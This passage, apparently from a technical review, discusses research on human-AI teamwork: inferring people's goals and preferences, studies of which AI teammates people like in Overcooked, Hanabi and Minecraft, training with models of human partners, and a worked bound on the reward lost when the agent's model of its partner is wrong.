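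At the other extreme, Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the person always responds optimally and that for every possible set of transition probabilities M(s′ | s, b), the agent has a policy g with P_g = M. They prove that the agent then has a policy to which the person's response fits only rewards of the form c·r + d, where r is the true reward, c is at least 0 and d is any constant. Except for the constant rewards (c = 0), all of these lead to the same best behaviour.

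The agent can use one episode to check a guess about the reward, but this result does not show that it can learn the reward in one episode, because the policy in the proof depends on the reward it is meant to reveal. The condition on P_g is also very strong, as Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge. A kitchen robot, for example, cannot make every action lead to any state it chooses.

In the experiments, the agent had weaker powers. It unlocked two of the four doors around a cart at each step in a 7 by 7 maze, and a simulated person steered the cart towards three rewards that the agent could not see. After a few episodes, the interactive agent was losing much less reward than an agent that had learned only from the response to its first policy. When the simulated person made mistakes, watching more runs in the same maze helped, but watching runs in new mazes helped far more. Each average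 comes from only five or ten runs, and no real people took part.

In a kitchen, the agent could vary where it leaves the bowl. If a person walks past their own dispenser to fetch a bowl from the far counter, this seems to rule out a preference for the dispenser. But the model doesn't account for courtesy. If the person made the detour to avoid snubbing the agent, the model would attribute it to an especially strong preference for passed bowls, so a more demanding probe can also produce a larger error.

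One way to account for courtesy is to add a term for it to the reward function. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) assume that each member of a pair maximises r₁ + λr₂, where r₁ is their own reward, r₂ is their partner's and λ is their concern for others. Someone might take the bowl because they want it (a high r₁) or because it pleases their partner (a positive λ), and these motives can look the same within a single pair. Observing the same person with a different partner can distinguish them, because r₂ changes while r₁ and λ stay the same.

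Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on three simulated chefs who worked in pairs in a small Overcooked kitchen. With 1,000 recordings of one pair, the error in λ was 0.076, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Spreading the same number of recordings over all three pairs reduced that error to 0.008, and reduced the error in the chefs' own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. The method assumes that people know one another's rewards and care equally about every partner. Neither assumption is safe when one partner is a robot, since a person may well put up with more from a human colleague.

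### Learning from advice that people follow

In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tried Bayesian inference on real people. Twelve engineering students each played three missions, in which they searched 40 sites for gunmen. At every site, an agent advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took extra time, and going without it risked the soldier's health. The agent had to learn one number, w, which was the weight the person put on health. The weight on time was 1 − w.

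The model of behaviour in this study allows for giving way. If t is the person's trust in the agent, between 0 and 1, and q is the probability that they would choose the advised action on their own, then

P(the person follows the advice) = t + (1 − t)q.

With t = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.55, the same figure as for the bowl. Trust applies to everyone here, so people who would have chosen the advised action on their own with probability q = 0.9 follow the advice with probability 0.95. If a person follows one piece of advice, an even belief therefore rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 0.63, and if they reject it, the belief falls to 0.10. The agent learns less from a person's agreement when that person trusts it more.

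Each student worked with three versions of the agent. The first assumed the student had the same weights as the agent. The second learned the student's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but based its advice on its own weights. The third learned the student's weights and based its advice on them. Students reported the most trust in the third version on a standard questionnaire and followed its advice significantly more often.

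*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) repeats the comparison in a larger study of 54 students and shows that the result depended on the agents' initial information about what people value. For 24 students, the agents started with no such information, as in the first study. For the other 30, the agents started with weights estimated from earlier participants.

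| | Own weights, no learning | Learns, advises by own weights | Learns, advises by the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, uninformed start | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (of 40), uninformed start | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Average trust, informed start | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed (of 40), informed start | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |

With the informed start, learning about the individual made no difference to trust, and students said they were less willing to rely on the agent that adapted to them than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and Shi suggest this was because the adaptive agent seemed less predictable. Team performance did not differ significantly in either group. The benefit in the first study therefore seems to have come from replacing a bad guess about what students value, which a good average did just as well. However, the students were much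 alike, and an average would fit fewer people in a more varied group.

Neither study reports how close the learned weights came to the preferences that students stated on a slider beforehand. The trust results show that people liked the advice, which is weaker evidence that the agent inferred their goals correctly.

A more basic objection is that there may be no such weight to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version assume a person has a utility function and represent uncertainty only about which one. If some values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, nobody has a true exchange rate between injuries and minutes. A single weight may still predict choices well enough in a game with a health bar and a timer. But the Bayesian update produces a weight whether or not a single weight describes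 the person, and a poor fit would be hard to notice with only two possible actions at each site.

### What people think the agent is doing

People also give way because they guess what the agent is about to do. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) studied this on an 8-by-8 grid in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. The person and the agent each had two goals within reach, a star and a triangle, and they scored if both reached the same shape without colliding. They could see each other move but could not communicate.

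In the first experiment, 190 people each played 30 games and were told which goal to reach. A model that assumed they took the shortest path predicted 45 percent of their moves, while a neural network trained on other players' moves predicted 79 percent. Any method that infers goals by assuming optimal play could therefore be wrong about people's goals, even in a game this simple.

People were not much better at inferring the agent's goal. In the second experiment, 300 people watched traces of four to eight moves and guessed the goal. They were right only 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They did clearly better when the agent had been rewarded in training for moves that revealed its goal, and best when that training used a realistic model of human play.

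In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents, and this time the people chose the goal. The most successful agent had trained with a simulated partner that guesses the agent's goal from its moves and acts on the guess. It did significantly better than an agent trained on a model of human play that doesn't make such guesses.

Simulations show what this agent gives up if people do not respond to it.

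| Simulated partner | Agent trained for a partner who does not guess | Agent trained for a partner who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Does not guess the agent's goal | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Guesses the agent's goal and acts on it | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The success with real people suggests that many of them responded to the agent's moves, but it doesn't show that they reasoned as the model assumes. In a related test with 200 people and two possible goals, the model agreed with people's guesses only 58 percent of the time, so the agent may have gained as much from moving in an obvious direction as from modeling people's beliefs accurately.

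In one layout, this agent started by moving up towards its star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to the star. A self-play agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the same shape as the agent. The star and the triangle gave the same reward, but an observer who applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to those ten people would conclude that they preferred the star.

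## What people prefer in an AI teammate

A high score doesn't guarantee that someone liked working with an agent or would choose it again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu et al. (2021) had people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every rating.

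In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. They work together to play the cards of each colour in order, and they can give only a limited number of hints. A hint such as "this card is red" often has to carry a second meaning, such as "play it now". These second meanings are conventions, so partners who use different ones soon make mistakes.

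### Predicting which agents people will like

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will feel about it. They evaluated eight Hanabi agents, including RandomBot, which plays at random, without any human players, using measures based on task performance, information theory and game theory. They then ran an experiment in which 241 people rated the agents as teammates, and correlated the ratings with the measures.

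The diversity of an agent's actions, its strategic dominance and its ability to team with other AI predicted people's preferences better than the final score they reached with the agent.

Action diversity is how varied an agent's moves are, and its standard measure in information theory is entropy. An agent that uses four kinds of move equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, while an agent that uses one kind 97 percent of the time and each of the other three 1 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.24 bits.

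In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well with every partner and better with at least one. If agent A scores 18 with one partner and 12 with another, and agent B scores 15 and 10 with the same partners, A dominates B. If B scored 14 with the second partner, neither would dominate.

The ability to team with other AI is how well an agent plays with agents of other designs. It may predict how much people like an agent, because one that plays well with other designs can't be relying on signals that work only with its own copies.

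The evidence is too thin to justify adding these three measures to the training reward, although a developer can compute them all before anyone plays with the agent. Each measure has one value per agent, so the correlations rest on eight data points. If a correlation across eight agents is 0.8, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. More participants would make each agent's average rating more precise, but only testing more agents would add data points.

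A single unusual agent can also produce a correlation. If seven agents show no relation between some measure and liking, and RandomBot lies five standard deviations below their average on both, the correlation across all eight is 0.76. Siu and colleagues therefore report their correlations with and without RandomBot. They also caution that the measures were correlated with one another, which makes it hard to tell which ones people respond to, and that there were floor effects, where results bunch at the bottom of a scale.

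Even a strong correlation among existing agents could disappear once agents are trained to optimize the correlated measure. The most diverse possible player picks its moves at random, and the least diverse repeats a single move. Neither would make a good teammate, so rewarding more or less diversity would help only up to a point. For now, the correlations are more useful for deciding which agents to test with people first than as training rewards.

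To find out whether a trait makes people like an agent, researchers have to change that trait and hold the others constant. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) did this with Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours. Taking a coin of the partner's colour gives a player one point and takes two from the partner. They trained one agent with a reward based only on its own points and another with a reward based on both players' points. They then made a clumsy version of each by overriding half of its actions.

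In the first experiment, 101 people played with all four agents. They rated the agents that played for both players' benefit as much warmer, and the steady agents as more competent. They preferred both warmer agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it took fewer of their coins. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's preferences even after accounting for the score. But in Coins one player can gain by hurting the other. Warmth may matter less in a kitchen game, where that is impossible because both cooks earn the same points.

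### Control over the partner

Another way to make an agent a better partner is to let the person decide how it behaves. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) trained an Overcooked agent with adjustable extra rewards for jobs such as delivering dishes or putting onions in the pot. The agent could see the settings, so it learned a different way of playing for each. When delivery was set to "Discourage", the agent got 1 − 1 = 0 points for a dish it delivered itself, but still got 1 point for a dish the person delivered.

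In a first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with a self-play agent, without seeing or changing any settings. The new agent scored higher in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in those same four.

In the second experiment, 116 people could set their partner's "Delivering Dishes" and "Onions in Pot" to Encourage, Neutral or Discourage before each round. They also played with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and with one whose settings were hidden. After every round they rated the partner on sliders, which McDonald and Gonzalez divided into 21 steps. The table shows how many steps each factor added to the ratings, with the other factors held constant.

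| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the settings instead of having them hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Choosing the settings instead of having them hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Being able to choose the settings raised ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment slightly more than an extra dish did, so people evidently did not judge their partner by the score alone. But an agent that lowered the team's score by two dishes a round would probably lose the goodwill it gained by being controllable.

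After three rounds with each partner, people chose one for a final round. In every kitchen, the statistical model predicted that if scores were equal, most people would choose the partner they could control.

People often chose settings for this round that did not maximize the score, even though they earned a bonus for each dish. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings would have scored as well or better. In Forced Coordination, where the agent has to do both jobs, the vast majority encouraged both.

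McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people will give up points for a predictable partner. The ratings only weakly support this. People rated the partner no more predictable when they chose its settings than when they only saw them, but they rated it more effective and more enjoyable. Something besides predictability therefore made control attractive. People may have wanted a job of their own. They may also not have known which settings were best, because there were nine combinations and only three rounds to try them.

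People also expected more of the agent when they had chosen its settings. In that case, each one-step drop in their rating of how well the agent followed the settings went with a 0.73-step drop in their ratings of both effectiveness and enjoyment. When they had not chosen the settings, the drops were 0.55 steps for effectiveness and 0.57 for enjoyment. A kitchen robot with a "keep out of my way" button that works half the time might therefore annoy people more than one without a button.

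### Agents that people call adaptive

A person needs a button less if the agent adapts to them without one. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that chooses its actions using a record of the last five rounds with the same partner. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with CooT and with each of three other agents. Two, MEP and HSP, had trained with varied populations of partners. The third had learned to imitate good play and carried nothing over from one round to the next.

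| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation agent | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT ranked first on every measure, including score and how adaptive people found it. Among the lower-ranked agents, the imitation agent scored about 10 points more than HSP, but people rated it as less adaptive and a worse collaborator.

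The two ratings have a correlation of 0.99 across the four agents. With so few agents, this could be chance, but it could also mean that people formed one overall impression and used it to answer both questions. CooT was also rated only 0.2 points higher than MEP for adaptivity, even though MEP had no record of earlier rounds.

The written comments show that people's impressions of adaptation can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the 144 comments and checked its work by hand. Nine of the 36 people described CooT as adapting to them, but three said the same of the imitation agent. One of the three wrote that it "acts stupid at first but learns very fast", though the imitation agent could not have learned. This person had probably learned to work with the agent and gave it the credit. Others missed adaptation that CooT was built to provide, including one who complained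 that it "refused to adapt to my strategy".

A larger Overcooked study also found that the agent people rated as most adaptive scored highest. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called CECP with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens. Each of 73 people then played one game with CECP and one with each of five other agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. CECP scored significantly higher than the others, even though four of them had trained in the test kitchens and CECP had not. People gave it the highest rating for "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" and said it was less frustrating and got in their way less often.

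One game of 200 time steps gives a person little chance to see an agent change. Zhang and colleagues' simulations provide better evidence of adaptation. In one situation, with a skilled partner, CECP put its onion in the nearest pot, apparently because the partner was likely to help fill it. With a weak partner, it tended to choose a pot that needed just one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The same test has not been run with human partners.

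In both studies, adaptation may have raised the score, or a good score may have made the agent seem adaptive. A fairer test would compare CooT with a copy whose record of past rounds is erased before each round. If people rated the two agents differently in games with equal scores, the score could not explain the difference.

### What ratings, rankings and comments miss

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people rated an AI teammate after 21 games, and the result appeared to influence how well they thought its moves had matched their own. Their average satisfaction with the teammate was low, even though they won 13 of the games.

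Asking people about the process of working together instead of its outcome may help. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) presents two questionnaires that do this. One covers the agent's cooperative behaviour, such as whether it makes its intentions clear and accepts guidance. The other covers the feeling of being a team, including the person's own contribution. Across three studies with 409 people, both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. However, people fill them in after seeing the outcome, which may still influence their answers.

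A forced choice avoids the problem that two people may give different ratings to mean the same thing, but like a choice between two clips, it doesn't show how strong the preference is. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people ranked three agents.

| Agent | Average score | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476 | 48 |
| GOAT | 370 | 8 |
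| GAMMA | 356 | 10 |

PIP scored 29 percent higher than GOAT, and six times as many people ranked it first. The rankings don't measure how much more people liked PIP, because a small advantage that everyone notices is enough to win nearly every vote. People who disliked all three agents still had to rank one first, so a first-place vote doesn't necessarily mean they liked that agent.

Open comments can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, such as an agent that waits at an empty pot with a plate in its hand. They are weak evidence of how common a problem is, because people write down whatever comes to mind. In the CooT study, some participants described in detail how the agent's play had changed, while others wrote only "so-so" or "hahaha". Participants who didn't mention being blocked may have been blocked as often as those who complained about it.

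Researchers can also measure preferences by letting people choose whether to keep playing with an agent. In the last of their experiments, McKee and colleagues had 301 people each play one round of Coins with a single agent, then choose whether to play another round with it or alone. Their pay depended on the points they earned. Their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence again predicted the choice better than the score did. Politeness is less likely to influence this kind of choice, but the choice depends on the alternative as well as the agent. Someone who chooses to play alone may dislike this agent or may just prefer playing alone.

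## When the agent has access to the human's policy

An agent that knew exactly how its partner behaves would have a much easier problem than any described so far. Suppose the person follows a fixed policy h, and the agent knows the probability h(b | s) of every human action b in every state s. When planning, the agent can then treat the person as part of the kitchen, with actions that may be random but have known probabilities.

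### From two players to one

The agent can average over the person's actions. If it does a in state s, the probability of reaching s′ and the expected reward are

T_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

R_h(s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s) R(s, a, b).

These two functions depend only on the state and the agent's action, so they describe an ordinary task for one player. Its solution satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [R_h(s, a) + γ Σ T_h(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

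where V(s) is the most the team can still expect to earn from state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. Any agent policy g earns the same in this task as it would with the person, namely J(g, h). Solving the one-player task therefore gives the best response to h, as Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, point out. Kleine Büning and colleagues used the same averaging in the other direction, to show how the agent's policy changes the world that the person faces.

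In the bowl example with q = 0.8, passing earns an average of 8 points over the person's actions and fetching an onion earns 6, so an agent that knows q should pass in every round. It has nothing to learn by experimenting, and passing in this round doesn't affect whether the person takes the next bowl.

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows the points. If the goal is hidden, the task is still a one-player task, but it is partially observable, and the agent has to infer the goal from what the person does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried to solve such tasks in Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The partner was the same fixed model of a human builder in training and testing, so the assistant had as much access to its partner's policy as it could use.

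Knowing the partner's policy removes one problem, but learning to help can still be hard. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong and lost it points. With extra rewards and hints, it built 7 percent of the house. AssistanceZero built 27 percent and cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158. Its neural network predicts the finished house and the builder's next action separately, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan.

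### Flexibility and access

Bhambri and colleagues use two numbers to describe what an agent can know about its partner. Human flexibility is the number of different policies the person is willing to carry out for the task. Access to the human's policy is the fraction of training episodes in which the agent can obtain the person's real actions. In Specified Orchestration, flexibility and access are both 1.

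Their paper also defines an index of flexibility, ε, but does so inconsistently. For a person with a single policy, ε is 2 by the formula, 0 by the explanation under it, and 1 in the definition of Specified Orchestration. Simply counting the person's policies avoids this confusion.

Access here means that the agent sees which actions the person takes in the states that come up. This is weaker than knowing h, because the agent has to learn the rest of the policy from these samples.

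Flexibility is also different from adaptation. In the simulations, the program drew one of the person's policies at random at the start of each episode, whatever the agent had done before. How much a second policy helps or hurts depends on who chooses it and who knows about the choice. Suppose a person is willing to take every passed bowl or to take none:

| How the person chooses between the two policies | What the agent should do | Average points |
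|---|---|---|
| At random, without telling the agent | Fetch an onion (passing earns only 5) | 6 |
| At random, and tells the agent | Pass to a taker, otherwise fetch | 8 |
| To suit an agent that passes | Pass | 10 |

Flexibility is 2 in every row. The simulations correspond to the first row, in which a flexible person is simply a less predictable one.

### The simulations

Bhambri and colleagues used two kinds of tasks. In three highway tasks, the agent's car has to overtake the human's car and merge back in front of it, and the human cares which lane it uses. In one version, the agent earns 1 point per step when it is ahead in the human's lane and loses half a point when it is behind. It loses a full point per step for driving close alongside in the middle lane and earns a quarter of a point for driving in the far lane. The other five tasks split control of a simulated body between the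 partners: the walker described earlier, a cheetah, an ant, a swimmer and a hopper.

The experiments used the learning algorithm PEBBLE and two extensions of it, RUNE and SURF. RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where several reward models disagree. SURF supplements the labels with the reward model's own confident predictions about unlabelled pairs. Each condition had three runs.

No people took part, because scripted stand-ins supplied both the "human" actions and the labels.

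| Human policies | Access | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | All eight | Highest returns wherever there was a comparison |
| Three | 100% | Highway, cheetah | Lower, with the larger drop in cheetah |
| One | 50% | Highway | Sharp fall once the real actions ran out |
| One | 10% | Cheetah | Sharp fall once the real actions ran out |
| One | 0% | Highway, cheetah | Much lower |

The pattern was the same for all three algorithms, so it probably does not depend on the details of any one algorithm. The results are weaker evidence about how much access an agent needs. The 50 percent and 10 percent conditions used different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of access, and the other four bodies always had full access. A useful experiment would test one task at several intermediate levels of access.

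The timing of the fall also raises a question about what the curves measure. Once the real actions ran out, the program moved the human's half of the cheetah at random. If the plotted returns came from those same episodes, the random movement would have lowered them at once, even if the agent had forgotten nothing. Testing each trained agent with the original human policy would separate the damage to learning from the effect of a partner that moves at random.

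### Imagined human actions

Training an agent with random human actions is also likely to harm its learning, most obviously because the agent learns the best response to a random human. If an imagined person takes half of all passed bowls, passing earns 5 points and fetching onions earns 6, so the agent learns to fetch onions. It will also fetch onions with a real person who would have taken eight bowls in ten, even though passing would earn more.

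The error is larger in a full kitchen. If picking up the bowl takes three particular moves in a row and the imagined person chooses among six actions at random, they have a 1 in 216 chance of picking it up in their first three moves.

Random actions also spoil the clips from which the agent learns the reward, because the person has to compare recordings in which their own half of the team moves at random. When a randomly moving right leg makes the walker fall in both clips, the label only records which fall was less bad, and the reward model learns nothing about good walking even if the label is correct.

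Nika and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data coverage. To learn what happens next, an algorithm needs data on enough situations and actions at each step. To learn the reward, it needs pairs of clips that differ in the features that matter, because a choice between two clips gives information only about how their rewards differ. Random movement can supply plenty of data for learning what happens next but few useful pairs of clips. Zhang and colleagues showed that recordings of an equilibrium are not enough unless the data also include departures from it by one player at a time. Data from a random partner have the opposite gap, with many departures but hardly any examples of teamwork.

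Each problem makes the other worse. Once the agent stops passing bowls, new clips contain no passed bowls, so later labels cannot correct the reward for passing them. PEBBLE's relabelling does not help either, because it updates the scores of old steps but leaves their random actions unchanged.

### Specified Orchestration as an upper bound

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that Specified Orchestration gives a loose upper bound on how well preference-based learning can do in a team. For a single human policy h, this is correct in a narrow sense. No agent can earn more than

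max_g J(g, h),

and taking away access to h cannot raise this limit. Full access only makes the limit easier to reach.

The team can score higher than it does in Specified Orchestration if the person's policy also changes. Suppose the person never takes a passed bowl (q = 0). In Specified Orchestration, a perfectly informed agent then fetches onions, and the team earns 6 points. If the two instead agree to pass and take bowls, the person's policy changes and the team earns 10. The Specified Orchestration score is therefore 4 points too low to be an upper bound.

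Allowing more policies can never lower what the team could achieve, provided the person picks one that suits the agent. It lowered the scores in the simulations because a program picked the policy at random. The single policy in those simulations also had a partner policy known to fit it, but a real person's fixed habits may not have one.

Besides the agents described earlier, Carroll and colleagues trained one directly with the human proxy, the model of human play that served as the test partner. This agent had full access to its test partner's policy and also knew how points were scored. They call its score the "gold standard", but it was lower than the score of two self-play agents playing together, because the proxy's mistakes limited what any partner could earn with it.

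The measured scores are not an upper limit on what an agent can learn either, even for a fixed h. With the same full access to h, RUNE consistently outscored PEBBLE and SURF in the walker, hopper, ant and swimmer tasks. Specified Orchestration works well as a control condition because an unpredictable partner cannot explain an algorithm's failure there.

### Models in place of the person

A person can't act through a million training steps, so in practice the agent trains with a model of the person. The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the action a person took in a given state. Carroll and colleagues built their human model this way, then trained their agent in the one-player task created by making the model part of the environment.

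Carroll and colleagues' clones of human players sometimes repeated an action that had no effect, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made the clones move at random after three steps in one place. The clones were poor models of human play in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts.

How much such flaws matter depends on how the agent uses the model. In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that chooses its moves by search. It did well when given the test partner's exact policy, but when it used the clone instead, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. The agent trained by reinforcement learning tolerated the same kind of mismatch better.

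Reinforcement learning can fail in a different way, by finding moves that work only because the clone reacts to them oddly. Hu, Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). Their clone, trained on about 235,000 games, averaged 19.7 points out of 25 when playing with a copy of itself. An agent trained as the clone's best response scored 23.2 with the clone, which they thought suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

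Their remedy keeps both the human model and the agent close to recorded play. In the search that improves the human model, an action a has probability

P(a) ∝ c(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where c(a) is the clone's probability for the action, Q(a) is its estimated long-run value, and λ sets how strongly the result sticks to human habits. Suppose the clone gives a usual move a probability of 0.9 and an unusual one 0.1, and the unusual move is worth 2 points more. With λ = 10, the unusual move's probability rises only to 0.12. With λ = 1, it rises to 0.45.

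Hu and colleagues trained an agent with models that used several values of λ to imitate players of different strengths, and added a cautious search during play to catch serious mistakes. With 56 people of mixed ability, the agent averaged 17.2 points, compared with 16.7 for the plain best response to a clone and 14.5 for human experts. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. In repeated games with experts, the new agent scored 22.2 and the plain one 21.2 (p = 0.097). These results are at best suggestive evidence that the extra steps help real partners. The plain best response did better with strangers than human experts did, so an imperfect clone can still be a useful training partner.

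Few tasks have hundreds of thousands of recorded games. Yang and colleagues' optimal behaviour prior needs less human data because it starts training from better weights. A cloned network normally starts with random weights, which amounts to assuming, before training, that people act almost at random. Yang and colleagues instead start with the weights of an agent that already plays well with itself, reasoning that people are usually closer to optimal than to random, and then train on human games. In tests with simulated partners, in kitchens the models had not been trained on, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, while agents trained with the improved clones did best.

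By this reasoning, imagining random actions is about the worst guess available, because the agent then assumes that people act at random, an assumption that no data can correct.

Some human errors are consistent, so a person who has left three bowls on the counter will probably leave the fourth. Ordinary noise models would miss this pattern because they treat each mistake as independent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) accounts for it by starting with a probability distribution over whole policies and updating it as the person acts. The method matched behavior-cloned models at prediction and collaboration while using far less human data.

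The model that predicts people best is not necessarily the best one to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a Minecraft builder, most fitted to 18 sessions with five people. Four of the eight show this trade-off. A lower prediction loss means more accurate predictions.

| Model of the builder | Prediction loss for people with an assistant | Share of the house finished alone in 20 minutes |
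|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.24 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (AlphaZero) | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.99 | 71% |
| Clone with human-regularised search | 2.20 | 91% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

The clone predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up, so it builds more slowly than real people. Adding search makes its predictions slightly less accurate but brings its pace close to a human's. Assistants trained with clones that use search also worked best with other simulated builders. Real people needed significantly fewer actions with such an assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

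A model of the partner can also guide the agent during play. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two sets of if-then rules for Overcooked. One predicts what the partner will do, and the other uses the prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if the partner is about to deliver the finished soup, the agent starts on onions for the next pot.

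They compared this agent with two reduced versions. In one, the language model still wrote the prediction rules, but the action rules did not use their output. The other had no prediction rules. With AI partners, the version without prediction rules scored lowest in all ten combinations of kitchen and starting role, averaging 145 points. The full agent averaged 154, and the version with unused predictions averaged 155. With people, the full agent had the highest average in all five kitchens, although not every difference was significant.

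Thinking about the partner while writing the rules therefore seems to help, but acting on a forecast at each step helps only if the forecast is accurate. The AI partners may have been harder to predict than people.

### The cost of a wrong model

We can also use the reduction to one player to work out how much reward can be lost when the agent's model of the person is wrong. Let ĥ be the agent's model of the person's policy h. The total variation distance between h and ĥ in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the person takes a bowl with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits, and the model gives 0.7 and 0.3 for these actions, the distance is 0.1. Suppose the distance is at most e in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

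Replacing h with ĥ changes the expected reward of a step by at most e. It also shifts at most a share e of the probability to different next states. No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so this shift costs at most e/(1 − γ) in later value. Let D be the largest difference the replacement can make to the value of any agent policy from any state. Then

D ≤ e + γ(e/(1 − γ) + D), and so D ≤ e/(1 − γ)².

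Now let g\* be the best response to the real person and ĝ the best response to the model. The loss from using ĝ splits into three parts:

J(g\*, h) − J(ĝ, h) = [J(g\*, h) − J(g\*, ĥ)] + [J(g\*, ĥ) − J(ĝ, ĥ)] + [J(ĝ, ĥ) − J(ĝ, h)].

The first and last parts are at most D each. The middle part is at most 0, because ĝ is the best policy for the model. The agent therefore loses at most

2e/(1 − γ)².

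The first step is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model of the world.

With γ = 0.9, the team can earn at most 10 points. An error of e = 0.01 lowers the score by at most 2 points. At e = 0.05 the bound reaches 10 points, so it excludes no possible loss. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the standard argument counts some of the same error repeatedly, because probability that has already been misplaced cannot be misplaced again. The paper's sharper version of D lowers the bound at e = 0.05 from 10 points to 6.9, which is still most of the maximum score.

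The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. In the bowl example, an error in the model's q changes the agent's action only if it crosses the threshold of 0.6. Suppose the true q is 0.8 in a single round. If the model's q is 0.7, the agent still passes and loses nothing. If the model's q is 0.5, the agent fetches an onion and loses 2 points, while the bound allows a loss of 6.

A developer also cannot work out e from a model's prediction accuracy, because accuracy depends partly on how random the person's choices are. Hu and colleagues' clone predicted 64 percent of moves in unseen games, but even a perfect model of someone who tosses a coin would be right only half the time. In addition, e has to hold in every state, including those that never appear in recordings of people. A best response to the model may steer towards those states if the model behaves favourably there.

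When an agent trains with several models of the person, any one of them can be less accurate. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses a similar bound for games of fixed length to argue for training with a varied population of partners. If the person is close to one member of the population, the agent's score with the person cannot be much worse than its score with that member. This helps only if the agent does well with that member, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

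### When the person changes with the agent

The derivation uses the same h for both agent policies, g\* and ĝ. If the person behaves differently with a different agent, no single h applies to both policies, and the bound fails.

For example, suppose a person takes 80 percent of passed bowls when the agent passes occasionally, but only 30 percent when it passes every time, because they find that annoying. A developer records games with an agent that passes occasionally and fits a model that matches the recorded behaviour perfectly, so e = 0 there. The best response to this model is to pass every time. The bound implies that an agent doing this loses nothing, but it earns 3 points per round when it could have earned 6 by fetching onions.

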